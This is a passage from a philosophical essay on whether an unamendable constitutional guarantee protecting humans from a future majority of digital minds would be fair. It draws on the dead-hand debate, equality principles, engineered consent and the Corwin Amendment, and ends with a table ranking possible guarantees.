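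Making the enforcers temporary might not remove the danger. MacAskill warns of "lock-in escape velocity", in which rulers who are secure for ten years use that time to secure another twenty, and then use those to secure forty. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists all change except by a few approved means, such as democratic voting. That would be a sensible safeguard against most tyrants, but enforcers protecting a human minority would have to resist democratic votes.

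## Whether it is fair to bind a future digital majority

If a permanent guarantee for humans worked, most citizens of a later society would live under a rule that they had not made and could not change. People have argued since the eighteenth century about whether one generation may bind the next. Digital citizens could also object that the rule favours humans because of how humans came into existence, and that the people who wrote it might have been wrong.

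### The dead hand

Thomas Jefferson objected to binding future generations in a letter to James Madison in September 1789. He wrote that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but has no right to burden the next. He used the French naturalist Buffon's mortality tables to calculate that half of the adults alive on any given day would be dead within 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this up to 19 years, which is also about the average lifespan of real constitutions, and concluded that every constitution and every law should lapse after that time.

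Thomas Paine made a similar argument in *Rights of Man* (1791) against Edmund Burke, who held that the English Parliament of 1688 had bound the nation to its monarchy for ever. Paine called "governing beyond the grave" the most insolent of tyrannies. He still accepted old laws as valid, because the living could repeal them and chose not to, and "the non-repealing passes for consent". That defence covers almost any ordinary law but not an unamendable clause, because leaving a clause in place does not show consent when repealing it is forbidden.

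In his February 1790 reply to Jefferson, Madison worried that property would lose its value as each expiry date approached. He also pointed out that the living inherit improvements as well as burdens, so they may owe something in return. Digital minds would inherit a great deal from humans, including their hardware, their science and probably the writing that trained them. But this debt has limits. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad borrow an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in which having supported a colleague's pay rise does not give someone the right to punch her in the nose. The inheritance seems to be a better reason for digital minds to support humans financially than to let humans rule them.

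Jefferson proposed that constitutions expire after 19 years, when by his calculation most of the adults alive at their adoption would have died. That timing would also work badly in a society of humans and digital minds. In Caviola and Saad's median forecasts, the digital population would pass eight billion about six and a half years after the first digital mind appeared. If all of those minds could vote, most voters would have had no say in adopting the constitution, even though most of the people who adopted it would still be alive.

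### Binding oneself and binding others

In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), the political theorist Stephen Holmes argued that Jefferson and Paine had treated constitutional rules only as restraints, when many of these rules create the powers they regulate. An electorate cannot choose a government without rules about who votes and how to count the votes, and a generation that had to settle such things from scratch would have less freedom to do anything else. This is a good argument for entrenching elections and free speech, but a weak one for entrenching a human chamber, because a digital electorate could govern itself well without one.

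Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, compared constitutions to Ulysses, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. A people might bind itself while calm against what it would do in a panic. Elster withdrew much of the comparison in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) because he had come to think that constitution-makers mostly try to bind other people. Unamendable guarantees for humans would be an unusually clear case of this, since humans do not expect to be tempted to abolish their own rights and would be binding future digital voters instead.

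Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, objects in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) even to a people binding itself. He contrasts a man who gives a friend his car keys before a party, knowing he will judge badly later, with Bridget, who decides after much doubt to believe in a personal God. She locks up her theological library and gives a friend the key, with orders never to return it. Months later her doubts revive and she asks for the key. Her judgment is not impaired, so a friend who refuses is taking sides in her argument with herself. Waldron thinks voters who want to revise a constitutional right are usually like Bridget. They have thought about it and disagree, and he sees no fairer way to settle the disagreement than a vote.

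Waldron's later article *The Core of the Case against Judicial Review* (2006) limited the argument to societies where most people take minority rights seriously. He also distinguished the minority that loses a vote from the minority whose rights are at stake. These are often different people, as with abortion, where there are men and women on both sides. The danger of tyranny is greatest when they are the same people. This would be the case if digital citizens voted to stop feeding humans and nearly all humans were opposed, so a human veto over such a vote is easier to defend against Waldron's argument than a veto over taxes or foreign policy.

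### Founders who are still alive

Jefferson and Paine objected to the dead binding the living. The humans who wrote a guarantee would live under it alongside the digital majority, perhaps for a very long time, since Bostrom and Shulman expect advanced AI to make extreme longevity possible. Jefferson's premise that the earth belongs to the living would then support those humans' claim, because they would still be alive.

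This makes some kinds of entrenchment easier to justify than others. Under a group-consent rule, the humans alive at the time decide whether to keep the guarantee or trade it for something better. An unamendable clause takes that choice away from them too. Humans born a century later could not lawfully give up a useless veto in exchange for land or money, so they could raise Paine's objection just as the digital majority could.

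Living founders have a different problem because they are judges in their own cause. Ordinary generations also take turns, since people bound by their grandparents can bind their own grandchildren, but a designed digital mind would never have a turn as a human.

The best reply is that digital minds might also gain from the bargain. Humans who felt secure would have less reason to deny digital minds citizenship or shut them down. John Rawls allowed for something like this in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he accepted unequal political rights if those with the smaller share would agree to them in return for better protection of their other liberties. Early digital citizens might well agree on those terms. Later ones would get much less in return, because humans could no longer withhold anything from them. By then the guarantee would depend mainly on a promise. Bostrom and Shulman count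 promises among the reasons for treating beings of equal status differently, but it is doubtful that earlier minds' promises bind a mind built thirty years later.

### Privilege by birth

Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed two principles in 2014 that bear directly on any rule favouring humans, and Shulman and Bostrom adopt them as a test:

- **Substrate non-discrimination:** what a mind is made of makes no difference to its moral status, as long as its functioning and conscious experience are the same.
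- **Ontogeny non-discrimination:** on the same condition, a mind's origin makes no difference either, so it does not matter whether it was born, copied or built.

Suppose a woman and an exact emulation of her live in the same city, and only the woman may vote for the human chamber. Under both principles the two have equal moral status, so the chamber's defenders need some other reason to deny the emulation that vote.

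There may be a justification for favouring humans, because equal status does not always require equal treatment. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a doctor might give a scarce treatment to the younger of two patients, who will benefit more, and that parents may favour their own children. They also mention theories in which status depends partly on relationships, so that a baby or a pet has a higher status than its mental abilities alone would suggest. None of this clearly favours humans as a class. Shulman and Bostrom observe that people may have closer ties to a digital adviser or assistant than to a human stranger on the other side of the world.

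Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue for equality more directly, saying that artificial persons who met Rawls's definition would be free and equal citizens with a claim to "full political enfranchisement". Rawls treated the abilities in that definition as a "range property", like being inside a circle. Every point inside a circle is equally inside it, whatever its distance from the centre. Citizens above the minimum therefore have equal standing, however much their abilities differ.

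Humans have a strong interest in keeping the idea that political equality doesn't depend on moral rank. Shulman and Bostrom discuss "super-patients", beings whose moral status might exceed a human's because their mental capacities do. Anyone who argues that humans deserve extra votes because they rank higher invites digital minds to make the same argument later, with better evidence. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar similarly argue that ranking citizens by how much they can feel would create a caste system, and note that humans would lose the top place if engineers built something more sentient.

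Defenders of reserving a share of power for humans could reply that democracies already tolerate very unequal votes. The 62-to-1 ratio in the earlier example of a world legislature is smaller than the one in the US Senate, where a resident of Wyoming has almost 70 times as much representation as a resident of California. But many Americans think that is unfair too, a Californian can gain the extra representation by moving to Wyoming, and building more data centres does not increase the Senate ratio. The European Court of Human Rights has also found that Bosnia's constitution discriminates by tying eligibility for office to a person's origins.

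Shulman and Bostrom defend preserving some human property and social privileges as a practical compromise between people who are unsure which moral theory is right and might otherwise fight. They do not claim that humans are worth more or rest their case on favouring one's own kind, and they ask whether human privilege would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. The compromise is easier because even 0.01% of resources could make humans rich. Political power is different, because economic growth cannot produce more of it, and any weight that human votes gain comes from everyone else's.

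### The case against digital citizenship

Hoel and Aguirre reject the premise that digital minds have an equal claim. They hold that natural personhood belongs to rational beings with a unified conscious life that lasts over time and includes real happiness and suffering. They think present neural networks probably have no such life, and that the swarm-like way leading systems now run makes a single enduring subject even less likely. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, adds the political argument that rights free their holders from control and that, because AIs are easy to clone, their votes would rapidly outweigh all human votes.

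The first argument is plausible for today's systems but much weaker for a humanlike emulation such as Bradley and Saad's Emma. Bradley and Saad hold that rational agents like her have a significant interest in having a say over the arrangements that shape their lives. In their view, a welfare officer at the company that made her would not satisfy that interest, because laws and markets far beyond the company also affect her.

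The political argument explains why humans would be afraid, but being outnumbered is not evidence that the newcomers lack a claim to vote. White South Africans were right that Black voters would outvote them, and this did not justify denying Black people the vote. Copying does matter, because someone can make copies to win an election, but that seems a better reason to limit copying or make copies share a vote than to exclude every digital mind forever.

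Hoel and Aguirre also propose avoiding the conflict by having developers use "qualiaphobic" networks, designed to have as little capacity for consciousness as possible. If they are right about what personhood requires, a society that built only such systems could refuse them the vote without wronging anyone. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would disagree, since they think a system without feelings could still be a person. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, go further than Hoel and Aguirre and argue that machines are not the kind of thing that anyone can grant or deny rights. If so, a constitution cannot be unfair to a digital majority.

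It would be rash to assume that digital minds are not persons. Bradley and Saad argue that even a 1% chance that a being has interests like a human's is enough to require some justification for how people treat it. If a trillion digital minds each have a 1% chance of being persons, the expected number of persons is ten billion, more than the number of living humans. This does not entitle them to ten billion votes, because probably either nearly all of them are persons or nearly none are, but it makes confidently excluding them hard to defend.

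An intermediate legal status might postpone the problem. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can assign separately. The Future of Life Institute's *should ais be people too* distinguishes a "thin" personhood, like a company's, from a "thick" one that includes free speech and the vote. Thin personhood would let digital minds defend some of their interests without creating a digital majority. For a mind like Emma's, though, it could only be temporary, since it would leave her subject to laws she had no influence over.

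### Consent by design

Builders could try to answer every complaint by making minds that approve of the guarantee. Shulman and Bostrom consider whether that would be wrong in itself. Philosophers such as Jürgen Habermas and Michael Sandel have objected to parents engineering a child's inclinations, partly because it bypasses the child's own will. Shulman and Bostrom note two differences between that case and designing a digital mind. Parents can leave a child's genes alone, but programmers must choose some training objective because they have no natural default. An engineered child might also have buried desires that conflict with the implanted one, whereas a digital mind could be more unified.

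These replies may show that builders can permissibly create such minds, but not that the minds' agreement does much to make the terms fair. If builders could make minds that agreed to any terms, from a narrow human veto to slavery, their agreement would be evidence of the builders' skill rather than of the terms' fairness. Bostrom and Shulman accept that informed consent is an unreliable safeguard when someone has engineered it. They add that a single unusually compliant individual could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass.

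Bradley and Saad discuss Sun Probe, a conscious scientific instrument imagined by Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza. Its makers give it a deep desire to plunge into the sun and report what it finds, and it does so with joy. Bradley and Saad doubt that creating Sun Probe is acceptable. Even if it is, a real mind would not start out with finished values, so its builders would have to shape it over a long period before it could agree to anything. If they deceived it while doing so, its later consent would not be informed. Bradley and Saad also think such a mind should be able to reflect on its values and change them, after which its original consent might no longer hold.

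That creates a dilemma for anyone who wants permanent support for the guarantee. Rawls defines a person partly by the ability to revise a conception of the good. A mind that has this ability may stop supporting the guarantee. A mind that lacks it may not be a person, in which case its support would not count as a vote. Many humans have one or two commitments they would never reconsider and are still persons, so the dilemma is not decisive. But a mind's consent can justify less as its builders fix more of its politics.

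Consent would mean more if several developers had built the consenting minds for other purposes, and if those minds knew the alternatives and could refuse without being retrained in response. Approval that developers design into a mind has some value even where it justifies nothing, because a citizen who is happy with the human veto suffers less under it than one who resents it.

### Entrenching a mistake

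In early 1861, after seven slave states had left the Union, Congress tried to keep the rest from leaving with the Corwin Amendment. It would have barred any later amendment that gave Congress power to abolish or interfere with a state's "domestic institutions", including slavery. The House approved it by 133 votes to 65 and the Senate by 24 to 12, exactly two-thirds. The nearly four million people in slavery had no say. Abraham Lincoln said in his inaugural address that he had no objection to making such a protection "express and irrevocable".

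War began the next month, and only a handful of states ratified the proposal. In December 1865 the country instead ratified the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery. The Corwin Amendment might not have prevented that even if enough states had ratified it. On Roznai's theory, a later amendment could have repealed it. A lawyer could also have argued that it barred only amendments giving Congress power over slavery, not an amendment abolishing slavery directly. Still, it would have given slavery's defenders a respectable constitutional argument against abolition.

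An equally rigid ban on slavery would have been good, so one could object that the Corwin Amendment was wrong only because of what it protected. But Lincoln and two-thirds of Congress were willing to entrench slavery for the sake of peace, which suggests that frightened people are bad at telling good permanent clauses from bad ones. The precedent is the strongest argument against permanently guaranteeing humans a broad share of power while companies still own digital minds, since humans could use that share to keep such ownership legal. It is a much weaker argument against permanently guaranteeing a right to food.

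Drafters would also have trouble seeing their own mistakes. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that humans can imagine an artificial person's standpoint well enough to judge what it could fairly accept. They suspect that a system trained on the whole record of human writing would understand humans better than humans understood it. This is a good reason to consult early digital minds on the text, even before they can vote on it.

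Refusing to entrench anything could also be a mistake, and a worse one. If humans left themselves unprotected and a later majority let them die out, nobody could correct the error, whereas an unnecessary subsistence guarantee would waste a tiny part of a huge economy. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many specific permanent choices early, especially ones that might remove the will to reverse them. Keeping humans alive leaves later societies free to decide how humans and digital minds should live together, while fixing who governs makes much of that decision for them.

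### Protection without a special status

Humans might not need a privilege if ordinary rights protected them well enough. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, argue that human rights law would still protect humans even if some AI systems became legal persons. Treaties already oblige states to protect everyone's life and security. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that this duty can include protecting people from private attackers, and Alexander and Simon think it would also include protecting them from AI.

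Alexander and Simon assume that an AI person would have a right to continued existence, and ask how a court would weigh it against human safety. When rights conflict, a court asks whether a restriction on one party serves a legitimate aim and goes no further than necessary. A mandatory off-switch could pass this test if it only suspended the system and saved its weights and current state, but permanent deletion would be much harder to justify. Alexander and Simon compare suspension to quarantine, which limits a person's liberty without ending a life.

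They add that humans might qualify for extra protection as a vulnerable class, as disabled people sometimes do. In *Çam v. Turkey* (2016), the European Court upheld a blind student's claim to reasonable accommodation at school. Such protection largely avoids the equality objection because it depends on need, not ancestry. A digital mind that cannot leave failing hardware could also claim it. A court could also reasonably treat detaining a human as more serious, since a detained human loses part of her life, while a suspended AI can resume where it stopped.

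But Alexander and Simon mostly analyse United States law as humans now apply it, and balancing rights could give different results in a digital society. They note that courts commonly put the safety of a group ahead of the liberty of an individual. In a society with a trillion digital citizens, that group would usually be digital. Humans would be safer relying on peremptory norms, such as the ban on genocide, which allow no exceptions. Rights-balancing would also give humans no part in making the laws that courts applied to them.

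### Which guarantees are easiest to justify

| Guarantee | Dead-hand objection | Equality objection | Danger of entrenching a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rights for every person | Weak, since later citizens hold the same rights | Weak, if each person gets what he, she or it needs | Low |
| Human veto over a few vital matters | Weak while living humans can waive it | Moderate | Moderate |
| Guarantee with renewal dates | Weak | Depends on what it guarantees | Low, but it may lapse when humans need it |
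| Fixed human share of general power | Strong | Strong, and stronger as the digital population grows | High |

An unamendable guarantee of minimum basic rights is the easiest to defend, because a digital citizen would have little reason to object to a rule that also protected her. The guarantee could be fairly generous. Every person could have a right to life, to freedom from torture and to the means of subsistence, which would be food and medicine for a human and electricity and hardware for a digital mind. The right to subsistence would need some limit on copying, or its cost could grow indefinitely.

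A veto requires more justification because it lets a small group stop a large one. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argued in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stake in it. That supports a human veto over, say, the oxygen content of the air, which is vital to humans and hardly matters to most software, but not one over the budget of a mostly digital state, where digital minds would have far more at stake. The human veto would also be fairer if digital citizens had a veto over rules about deleting or rewriting them. Humans could still abuse theirs, for example by demanding a huge payment to allow a harmless factory, so the constitution would have to define the protected matters narrowly.

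Renewal dates reduce the risk of a lasting mistake, but their effect depends on who votes on renewal. If all citizens vote, a digital majority can end the guarantee on the renewal date. If only humans vote, they will probably renew it every time. A compromise would keep the guarantee in force unless digital citizens voted twice, ten calendar years apart, to end it. Ending the rights to life and subsistence would also require a human vote. Humans would then have at least a decade's warning before losing any other right.

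Permanently reserving a share of general power for humans is the hardest option to justify by every criterion. Reserving a share is easiest to defend as a temporary measure, while humans can still withhold citizenship and digital minds gain something by reassuring them. A share that fell on a published schedule, perhaps from half of the seats to none over fifty years, would be easier to justify than a permanent tenth, even though it would give humans far more power at the start.
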